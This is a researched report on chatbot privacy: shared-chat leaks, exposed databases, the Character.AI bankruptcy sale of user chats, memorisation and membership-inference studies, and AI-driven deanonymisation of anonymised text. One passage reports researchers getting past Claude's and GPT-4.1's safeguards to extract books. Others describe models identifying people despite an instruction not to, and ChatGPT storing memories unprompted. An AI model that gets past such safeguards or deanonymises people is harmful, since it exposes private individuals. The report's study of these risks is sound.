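| Grok, August 2025 | Shared chats that search engines had listed | More than 370,000 | Did not answer the journalists |
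| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | Full chat histories in an open database | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | Closed the gap within hours, according to the researcher who found it |

ChatGPT users can create a link that shows a copy of a conversation to anyone who opens it. In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox that made such a copy "discoverable", with a note in smaller type that it could appear in web searches. At the end of July, *Fast Company* searched Google for these pages and found people discussing their health and relationships. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called the option a "short-lived experiment" and said it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Shortly afterwards 404 Media reported that nearly 100,000 chats had been collected. OpenAI could take its pages out of search results, but it could not recall copies that other people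 had downloaded.

Grok's case was worse for users because, as *Forbes* reported, its share button gave no warning that search engines could list the page. Someone who shared a chat with one friend was in effect publishing it. Earlier that month Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, had endorsed a post claiming that Grok had "no such sharing feature".

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, let people post chats to a public feed called Discover, where strangers could read them without using a search engine. They found medical and legal questions there, some with the writer's name attached. People had downloaded the app about 6.5 million times by mid-June, according to figures that TechCrunch quoted, but only some of them posted anything.

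None of these three cases was a break-in. The fault probably lay in the design, because three companies had the same problem within about three months, and in most apps "share" means sending something to a particular person. The companies could fairly say that users had pressed the button, and OpenAI had the strongest case because its checkbox mentioned web searches.

These cases also reveal little about stored chats in general. The 370,000 shared pages found on Google show how easily a person can give permission without knowing it. But because those pages exist at users' request, they don't show how long xAI keeps conversations that people never shared.

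### Databases that providers left open

The DeepSeek case is stronger evidence about storage, because no user had chosen to publish anything. In January 2025, as the Chinese chatbot was becoming popular worldwide, researchers at the security company Wiz checked its public systems for weaknesses. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held logs, records that software writes as it runs, dating back to 6 January, and some contained users' chats in plain text.

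A single message can produce many lines of log, so Wiz's figure of a million lines does not mean a million chats. It is unclear whether anyone else had copied the data before Wiz reported the exposure. Wiz did establish that DeepSeek had chat text in its operating records as well as in users' visible histories. A user who deleted a chat would have had no reason to think of the copy in those records.

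Software errors can also show one customer's chats to another. In March 2023, a bug in open-source software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Meta fixed a similar flaw in January 2025. A security researcher, Sandeep Hodkasia, had noticed that Meta AI gave each prompt a number and didn't check who was requesting it, so changing the number brought up a stranger's prompt and the reply. Meta paid Hodkasia $10,000 and said it had found no sign of abuse.

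The largest exposure in the table came from Chat & Ask AI, an app made by the little-known Turkish firm Codeway. The app is a "wrapper", which passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and displays the replies. Codeway stored the conversations with Firebase, a Google service for app makers, and configured it in a way that gave outsiders access. An independent researcher told 404 Media that the open files included complete chat histories, the time of each message and the model the user had picked.

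The app held the copies, so the leak would have happened even if the companies that built the models had kept nothing.

The same researcher then checked 200 iPhone apps for the mistake and found it in 103 of them. This is one of the few results in this area with a known total, so it helps in estimating how common the problem is, but only roughly, because the researcher did not pick the apps at random from the whole store.

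Lists of leaks are a poor way to compare companies. Security researchers find the databases that are easy to find, and a thief who copies chats quietly has no reason to announce it. A provider with good security can store far more than a careless app and never appear on one. The absence of a large leak of stored chats from Google, for example, is some evidence that Google protects its copies well, but not that it keeps few of them.

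### Character.AI: chats in a bankruptcy

A company can also lose control of its stored chats by running out of money. Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, often for weeks or months, and it keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In 2025, after complaints that its chatbots had drawn minors into sexual conversations and talk of self-harm, the company stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

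On 12 October 2026 its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Chapter 11 lets an American company reorganise or sell itself under court supervision. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the court's notice to interested parties, which covers the sale of "all or substantially all" of its assets, free of other people's claims on them. An ordinary sale of the business would thus include the servers' contents.

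US state attorneys general reacted within two days. Their first filing reserved the right to object later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks and users' data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract the company filed in early November contained none of the nine data conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

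On 14 November the company named an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million for everything except a technology licence that Disney was seeking. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported that the bidder had been set up one day before the company chose it. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reported that it belongs to a fund managed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

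The 60-page contract the two sides signed on 16 November is the clearest evidence that the chats were part of the deal. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the sale depends on a court order that lets users' chats and account data move to the buyer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order must also free the buyer from liability for anything that happened in users' chats before the sale closes.

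In the contract, Character Technologies made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators. Those promises expire on the day the sale closes, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterward.

In late November, forty-two attorneys general formally objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internet addresses and other technical data, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Nothing would require the buyer to protect the chats, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

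Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) also reports the states' claims that Character.AI linked each chat to the user's profile and gave risk scores to users it flagged. A buyer would therefore receive the company's judgements about people as well as their words. The states also say that some users confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians. The court has made no findings on these claims.

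The attorneys general also argued that the auction broke a line in the company's privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information". In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company replied that the auction was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that information was moving with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

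Someone who has talked to the same character for a year may want the service's new owner to have the history, and would be upset to find it gone. California's privacy law does not normally count the transfer of customer data to a business's new owner as a sale. But most people who read "we do not sell personal information" would not expect their private chats to go to an investment fund's new company after an auction. Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's policy rules out passing on personal data, the court can approve a sale that breaks the policy only after a hearing, with an independent privacy ombudsman to advise it.

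Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to Faisal. Disney will pay $20 million for its licence and some of the company's legal claims, and the company's announcement doesn't mention chats as part of that deal. The winning bid is about $1.50 for each US account and also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. The chats' main value to the buyer is probably that they give users a reason to stay.

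The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or associated data, to the buyer. A week earlier, the attorneys general had said those accounts were among the ones for sale. Their objection may have led to the change, but the company gave no reason for it.

The exclusion could still miss many chats that children wrote. A teenager who gave a false birth date when signing up may count as an adult. Someone who was 16 in 2023 is an adult now, and the announcement does not explain whether the company will exclude what that person typed at 16. It also does not explain what will happen to the excluded data. The company might prefer to erase it, but families are suing over harm to their children and may need the chats as evidence.

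The announcement includes a promise that the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI. That public promise has some value, but the November contract contains no matching duty. The judge could add one at the hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. However, the contract requires that the sale order place no obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted, so new conditions could put the deal at risk. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is waiting in case the deal fails.

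The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December 2026. Its announcement offers adults no way to refuse the transfer of their chats. They can delete their accounts before then, but they cannot check whether Character.AI has erased the stored copies by the time the new owner takes over.

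## What experiments show about memorised and anonymised data

Character.AI users who delete their accounts before the sale may get rid of their stored chats, but if the company has already trained models on those chats, deleting an account does not change those models. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether models retain private text from their training data. More recently, they have tested whether removing the names from a chat makes it anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic remove names before keeping copies that can outlast the original chat.

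### Measuring what a model has memorised

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) used the term "unintended memorization" for a model's ability to reveal training text that has nothing to do with its task. The term doesn't cover finishing the line "Mary had a little", which a model can do because countless documents contain it, and which threatens nobody's privacy. The researchers trained a small model on five megabytes of financial news plus one sentence containing a social security number. When they typed the start of that sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest, although it was far too small to have stored all the news.

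To measure the effect, they planted made-up secrets, known as canaries, in training data. They then checked how likely the trained model rated each canary compared with every other secret of the same form. Their measure is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The rank is the true secret's place in a list ordered from most to least likely, according to the model. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 29.9.

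| Rank of the true number | Exposure | What the model gives someone trying to guess it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 | The first guess is right |
| 1,000 | 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 | The thousandth guess is right |
| 500 million | 29.9 − 28.9 = 1.0 | No help |

If the model has learned nothing about the number, the number will on average rank halfway down the list. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, therefore treats an exposure of about 1 as indicating no memorisation. Each extra point of exposure halves the guesses needed to find the number.

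A model can have a high exposure for a secret and still not reveal it to an ordinary user. In one test, the planted number 281265017 ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who typed those words would have got a different number.

### Repetition, size and rarity

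Models memorise a text more strongly when they see it more often. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and that learned from the personal emails of millions of people. The researchers planted random phrases in the training data between one and 10,000 times, and found no measurable memorisation of the phrases planted least often. A phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure, a measure of memorisation, of only 10. This made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase, but the model was still unlikely to suggest it. A translation model that learned from just 100,000 pairs of sentences fully memorised a secret number that appeared four times in its training data.

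In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on larger models, with one billion or eight billion weights, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They inserted biographies and staged chats into the training text, some once and others up to 256 times, and held some back for comparison. The eight-billion-weight models memorised a text after fewer repeats. The larger training set weakened memorisation, because the same number of copies made up a smaller share of it.

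Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. The finished model had forgotten texts that the team inserted only in the first quarter. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout.

Outsiders could recover more about a person if they already knew more. With the smaller training set, the eight-billion-weight model was trained on some biographies 16 times. For those biographies, someone who knew the person's other details could get the model to supply a missing one with nearly 100% accuracy, but someone who knew only the name did much worse.

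A model is less likely to memorise a text that appears once in its training data than one that is repeated, but unusual content can raise the risk. A model can learn a random string of digits, for example, only by rote, because nothing else it has learned would help to predict it. Carlini and colleagues found that one model memorised random numbers more readily than random words.

The heart-clinic letter was uploaded only once, so a model that learns from trillions of tokens is unlikely to memorise it. Someone who pastes the same address block or confidential template into hundreds of chats probably runs a higher risk. Providers can reduce that risk by removing duplicates before training, though software that looks for identical documents may miss a passage repeated in different ones.

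### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Early studies by Carlini, Nasr and others showed that models memorised other training data as well as the secrets researchers had planted in it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to repeat real training text word for word. Providers have since added safeguards to the models and the software around them.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether those safeguards were enough by trying to recover novels from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3, and 4% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and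 Grok.

These were among the researchers' best results. They tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also an extreme case, since copies and long quotations of it are all over the web. The experiment shows that a commercial model can contain a long document almost whole, but we can learn little from it about a message that one person typed once. Providers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may behave differently.

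A model can also produce a passage from its training data without having memorised it, by guessing well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. It correctly supplied the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data, and for about 1.8% of similar passages it could not have seen. About 24% of the apparent recoveries were therefore probably good guesses.

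Cooper and colleagues also showed that Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised some passages from books even though the chance of its printing them was as low as one in 10²⁷, too low for anyone to see them appear by asking repeatedly. A model can thus keep a trace of a text that no user will ever extract, so a failed attempt to extract a text does not prove that the model never learned it.

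### How much text fits in a model

A model can memorise only a limited amount of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no grammar or facts to learn, so anything the models predicted better than chance had to come from memory. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that published estimates range from two to four bits.

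At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about seven terabytes of text, so it could store roughly one part in 2,000 of that text, too little to contain every document. When they trained models on more text than the models could store, the models began to learn general patterns instead of individual passages.

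This doesn't protect any particular document, because a model's capacity isn't spread evenly across its training data. It can memorise most of one novel and nothing from a million forum posts.

The proportions also change when a company fine-tunes an existing model, meaning it trains the model further on a small collection of its own data. Many companies do this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that one adapter stored about two bits per weight, and gives this as a lower bound. At that rate, an adapter with ten million weights could hold 2.5 megabytes, which is about the plain text of four novels or a few thousand short customer-service chats.

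A small experiment suggests that models can memorise details from the conversations they are fine-tuned on. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) describes a model with eight billion weights that was fine-tuned on 1,000 customer-service dialogues. It often reproduced what customers had asked for, such as a price range or a kind of food. The researchers compared it with a different model that had not seen the dialogues, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the two. Still, a shop or clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own customers' messages probably runs a greater risk of memorisation than a provider that mixes chats into a vast training set.

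### Why the chat format matters

When a model is fine-tuned on conversations, it usually learns to predict only the assistant's replies. The user's message serves as context, and training doesn't correct the model for failing to predict it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested how this affects secrets in the training data. The researchers built conversations in which a user asks for help rewriting an email and the reply ends with a four-digit code.

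In some of these conversations, the code appeared in both the user's message and the reply. The model learned to copy the code from the message, but could not recall it when the researchers later blanked it out there, even after many repetitions in training. In other conversations, the researchers blanked the code out of the message from the start. The model then had to link the code to the sender's name and address, and could memorise it after very few repetitions.

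This is mostly good news for the woman with the letter. A reply explaining her diagnosis would repeat words already in her message, so the model would mainly learn to copy. But the experiment also suggests that a privacy filter could backfire if it removed her name from the question and missed it in the reply, because training would then resemble the riskier version of the test. This is an inference from the result, since Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test real filters.

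Small changes in the design of the experiment could also hide memorisation. Codes that appeared twice seemed to be memorised when other codes in the same training run appeared up to 64 times, but when every code appeared only twice, the measure of memorisation fell to the level of chance. Codes placed late in training could leave a stronger trace than codes that appeared more often but earlier. A provider that plants a few canary codes and finds no memorisation should therefore try other tests before telling users that their chats are safe.

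If a provider trains on whole chats as plain text, the model learns to predict the user's words too. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained models this way on staged chats, each with a made-up username. They found that the models memorised the chats but did not easily connect them with a person. Given a username and ten short character descriptions, the models did little better than chance at picking the right description. Given a description and ten usernames, their best result was 34%, for chats repeated 64 times, against 10% for guessing. The team regards all such scores as lower bounds, because a better test might extract more.

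### Finding out whether a record was used for training

Just knowing that a text was in a training set can reveal something private, for example if the set consisted of chats with a clinic's assistant. Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a text was in the set. The best methods train many comparison models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

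In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models on public web text to test a method for detecting whether a record was in a model's training data. They scored the method by how often it rated a record from the training set above one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under realistic conditions the score stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. It rose from 0.62 to 0.744 when they trained a smaller model twice on half the data. The records easiest to detect were not the ones a model was most likely to reproduce, so a test of one risk is a poor guide to the other.

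Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models are trained on too much data for anyone to test reliably whether an average record was included. A user who suspects that a provider ignored an opt-out therefore has little chance of proving it from the model alone. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes that auditors open ordinary accounts, upload specially marked documents and rate the replies in a deliberate pattern, then look for the effect of that pattern in later models.

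### Limiting what a model can learn from one record

A developer can also limit the influence of each record in advance. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee of this kind. Imagine that a developer runs the same partly random training process on two sets of data that are identical except for one record. For any result that someone might look for in the finished model, the guarantee is that:

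probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, with smaller values giving more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. During training, the software caps how far any single example can move the weights, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains.

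In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, then the largest openly available language model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has one billion weights, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. An ε of 2 means that studying the model could multiply the odds that a passage was in the training data by at most about 7.4 (e²). Someone who began by thinking it equally likely either way could therefore become about 88% sure in the worst case. When the team tested about a million passages from the training data, the model didn't reproduce any of them, even approximately, whereas the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some.

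The guarantee covers a stretch of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) rather than a person. If ten stretches came from the same user, the exponent would be ten times as large, raising the factor from 7.4 to about 485 million, which guarantees almost nothing. To protect people who chat every day, a provider would have to apply the limit to all of each user's messages together, which would require more noise or more users.

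This kind of privacy also makes a model worse. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge and 52% on a set of school science questions, while an ordinary Google model of the same size scored 40% and 71%. Sinha and colleagues compare its abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier, though they expect the gap to narrow. A company competing to have the best chatbot is unlikely to accept that loss in its main model.

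Applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning would be less demanding than applying it throughout training. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can give a false sense of security, because it does not erase anything the model memorised earlier. That objection is fair for text from the web, but if a provider used people's chats only in fine-tuning, the guarantee would cover them.

### Why a learned record is hard to remove

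A model has no separate entry for the woman's letter that a developer could delete. Each adjustment to the weights depends on the ones before it, so the developer can't simply subtract the letter's effect later. Retraining the whole model each time someone asked to have their data removed would be too expensive.

Researchers are therefore developing methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a record. This is difficult partly because models can learn facts as well as exact wording. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on differently worded versions of the same biographies, outsiders could extract the personal details by rephrasing their questions. Stopping the model from repeating one sentence would not necessarily remove the fact. An unlearning method must also leave other people's biographies intact, which is one reason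 the team offers its models as a test for such methods.

It is also hard to check that unlearning has worked. Cooper and colleagues point out that a failed extraction doesn't prove that a model never learned a text. For the same reason, it doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it. Blocking a passage from the output is easier but leaves it in the weights, and Ahmed and colleagues got around such safeguards in two commercial models.

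Providers have better options before training than after it. They could leave sensitive chats out altogether, or use chats only early in training, so that later text would weaken what the model had memorised, as happened in *Hubble*. Either would help the woman more than a promise to remove her letter from a model that had already learned it.

### How little of this tests real chats

Almost none of these experiments looked for real people's chats in a real chatbot. Researchers used novels, Wikipedia, web pages, staged dialogues and planted codes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) used a model fine-tuned on emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The Smart Compose test came closest, since its model had learned from private emails, but it measured how well the model remembered planted phrases.

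The gap exists despite researchers' interest in memorisation. Mireshghallah and Li surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with other risks, such as using AI to work out facts about people. Outside researchers don't have the chats or the records of what went into each model. Providers have both and could test how often their models reproduce users' messages, but the OpenAI study used invented emails and public data.

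Roughly, the experiments suggest that a message one person sent once, mixed into the training data of a very large model, will probably never come out again in recognisable form. The risk is higher for text repeated across many chats, for small fine-tuned models and for anything a model learns late in training. For most users, the stored copy of a chat is more likely to cause trouble than the model is.

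### Whether a chat without names is anonymous

A stored chat can identify its author without containing a name. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a postcode, a date of birth and a gender together single out 87% of Americans. The heart-clinic letter contains a date of birth, and a stranger could infer the patient's gender and at least an approximate postcode from the greeting and the clinic's address.

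Free text used to offer some protection because a person had to read it, pick out the clues and look them up. AI models can now do this cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their professional profiles to their accounts. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summaries to an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and gave a wrong name for 25. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

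These people had not been hiding, so they were probably easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues therefore also tried transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had conducted using AI and published after removing identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand because no answer key exists. In an earlier test on the same interviews, the researcher Tianshi Li had identified six of 24 people.

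Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in the Anthropic collection, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and found 43 matches that held up to repeated checks, or 3.4% of the interviews. To get a test with known answers, they also had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Readers could not tell these interviews from real ones. Of the 15 combinations of model, settings and web access they tried, the best five each identified between 47% and 48% of the people.

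The figure for the invented interviews is much higher partly because everyone in them had a public web page, which the interviews drew on. Many people in the real interviews may have had no such page, although the researchers could also have missed matches they could not confirm. The higher figure is the better guide for a person with an online career history, but the risk from this method is much smaller for someone who is hardly present on the web.

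Without web access, three freely downloadable models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. For six of the combinations with web access, 89% to 97% of the answers that the model marked as highly confident were correct. Someone with a large collection of chats could therefore run a model on all of them and look only at the high-confidence answers.

Wrong identifications can also hurt people. In some cases the model missed the right name even though it was in the search results, and more than 80% of those answers named a specific wrong person. A stranger could then be linked to someone else's illness or debts.

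There is very little evidence from real chatbot conversations. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, examined 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions from their own research group. A model picked out 30 that raised privacy questions, and an agent then tried to identify who wrote them. It named one person correctly. The agent narrowed the candidates by location and workplace, then by research topic and publications, and matched events mentioned in the chats to that person's public career.

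The agent identified someone from only one session in 30, but the group had no more than 12 members, so it found at least one in 12 of them. Researchers also publish more about themselves than most people do, and the rate for the general public is unknown. Even a rate of one chat in 100,000 would mean 200 identifiable chats among the 20 million that OpenAI had to give the publishers.

An outsider needs a copy of the chat to run such a search. The people who might have one include reviewers, opposing lawyers, thieves and the new owner of a bankrupt company. Someone who already knows the woman might recognise her from the diagnosis and the name of her school, without using an AI model.

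### What filters catch and miss

Wen and Li used 143 of their invented interviews to test several ways of protecting a text. They chose only interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, so the results measure how much each method helps people who can be identified, not how many people can be identified overall.

| Protection | Share of characters changed | Average share of people identified |
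|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked with Presidio, a Microsoft tool | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masked with Presidio, then reworded | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Revealing passages removed by a model trained for the task | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying facts replaced with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| No change to the text; the searching model told not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% |

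After the names were masked, at least one of the 12 combinations in this test still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The software had worked as intended, but ordinary phrasing gave people away, such as a job described together with a project and the years it took. A filter that looks for names would find nothing to remove in a message like "I run the only bakery on the island and I've just been diagnosed with epilepsy."

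The result in the last row of the table looks best but offers the least protection, because a person who wants to identify someone can use a freely downloadable model and leave the instruction out. Even models that obeyed the instruction often did most of the work of identifying people. One version of Gemini never named anybody, but it found pages naming the right person for 62% of the interviews, and its answers usually described the evidence.

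Some clues to a user's identity, such as the language they write in, remain after a filter deletes personal details. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a test using real chats, including 172,509 conversations with OpenAI's models, from which the collectors had already removed the personal details they detected. The researchers left out chats that were not in English, partly because the language alone would make the users trivial to identify.

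Stronger filtering also destroys information, and a chat with every revealing fact removed or falsified may be useless for the purpose that justified keeping it. For example, billions of redactions made OpenAI's court sample "unusable". A provider has to choose between a useful copy and an anonymous one, and the user has no say in the choice.

Users can do roughly what a good filter does by covering the name and date of birth on a letter before they send it. Wen and Li's results suggest that it helps more to leave out or change facts that don't affect the answer, such as the town, the employer or the year. This doesn't always prevent identification. When the researchers planted false details, several of the models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

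## What people tell chatbots, and whether they consent

Leaving out details such as a town or an employer protects people only if they think to do it before sending a message. To learn what people type when nobody is advising them, researchers have offered a free chatbot in exchange for permission to publish the chats, or paid ChatGPT users for their chat histories.

### What people type

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied chats of the first kind. They took 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each internet address, from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. They used Microsoft software to search the text for identifiers such as names, organisations and email addresses, and GPT-4 to sort the chats by task and by sensitive topic. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's labels in each category by hand, found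 that nearly nine in ten were right, and dropped the categories where it did badly.

The software found identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where people might not expect to reveal anything personal. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, and some programmers had left their names or access keys in the code. Other chats contained no identifiers but were still sensitive, such as one asking how much cannabis to put in a drink.

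The overall rate of identifiers, more than 70%, probably overstates how often users shared private information, because the software also flagged names in made-up stories and mistook pieces of code for web addresses. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted erotic stories or to hide from OpenAI. But the researchers found a real passport number in the data even though WildChat's makers had already run software to remove personal details. The makers removed more of these details after the researchers reported the problem, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

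Newer studies use complete ChatGPT histories, which users can download and pass on. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 300 paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Half were American and the rest lived in four EU countries. All had held at least 100 conversations, so they were heavier users than most. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used the histories of paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, recruited through a similar site. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched the same volunteers' chats for health information.

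| Study | Material | Who labelled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 WildChat conversations | Microsoft software and GPT-4 | Identifiers in over 70% of queries; other sensitive topics in almost 15% |
| Karnam and colleagues | About 135,000 conversations from 300 people | GPT-4o | Personal data in 35% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages | Meta's Llama 3.3 | Personal information in 34.5% of messages |
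| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people | Llama 3.3 | Health information in 21% of conversations |

Most of these people wrote their messages before any researcher asked for them, so they weren't writing for an audience. But sharing the messages was voluntary, and people with the most to hide may have refused.

The rates also depend on what the researchers counted. Zaman and Hoque's 21% includes remarks about diet, exercise and sleep. Zaman and Garimella put each message with personal information into one category, and only about 5% of those messages, or less than 2% of all messages, went under physical or mental health. Zaman and Hoque rated 3.6% of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they combined a stigmatised illness with details that could identify the person. The labels also contain errors. Karnam and colleagues checked a sample of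 262 exchanges and found that GPT-4o had labelled personal data correctly 79% of the time.

Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of conversations about health, mental health, job applications or drafting emails. It appeared in over 35% of exchanges in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion, and in 18% to 20% of those in which they treated it as an adviser or assistant. In 2023, 60% to 70% of active participants revealed something personal in a given month, and by mid-2025 more than 90% did. Some of that rise may reflect people using ChatGPT more.

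Some disclosures were surely careless. About 8,000 messages in Zaman and Garimella's data contained login details, which people don't need to share to get help with a spreadsheet. But most of the personal information concerned work, education, habits or moods, and people often had to mention it to get a useful answer.

ChatGPT also saved some of what people said as memories without being asked. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them unprompted. About half contained psychological observations about the user. Zaman and Hoque put the share of unprompted memories at over 95%, after checking whether the message before each memory contained a phrase like "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi or Urdu. Their method could miss requests in unusual wording, but too few to change the result.

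### What users know and expect

Many Americans give chatbots medical information even though they worry about its privacy. KFF, a health research organisation, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, and 32% had turned to AI for health information (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026). KFF (2026) reported that 41% of these users had uploaded medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, which comes to 13% of all adults, or millions of people. In the same poll, 77% of the public said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as did 65% of the people who had uploaded some.

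Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults expect AI to make people's personal information less secure, while 3% expect AI to make it more secure. Pew recruits its panel from randomly sampled home addresses (The Next Web, 2026), so the result should hold nationwide.

Neither poll tested what people know about storage or training, and the studies that did have weaker samples. For *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used personal contacts to recruit 41 students, staff and alumni, mostly from computer science at a London university. Their summary includes the widely quoted finding that 76% lacked a basic understanding of privacy risks, but they don't explain in the results how they reached that figure. In the survey, 71% said they knew of at least two of the three risks listed. The study is better evidence that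 people tell a chatbot more than they write on a form. Participants answered similar questions in both, and gave longer and more revealing answers to the chatbot.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) covers a larger group but comes from a company that offers its own chat service and gains when people distrust its larger competitors. According to CyberInsider, 53% of respondents did not know or weren't sure that companies may train AI on conversations. Only 25% knew that courts or police could demand the records.

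Watching people work avoids relying on what they say about themselves. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, used a poster to recruit ten computing students at an American university. The students sorted emails and searched contracts with a copy of ChatGPT, without knowing the study was about privacy. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers.

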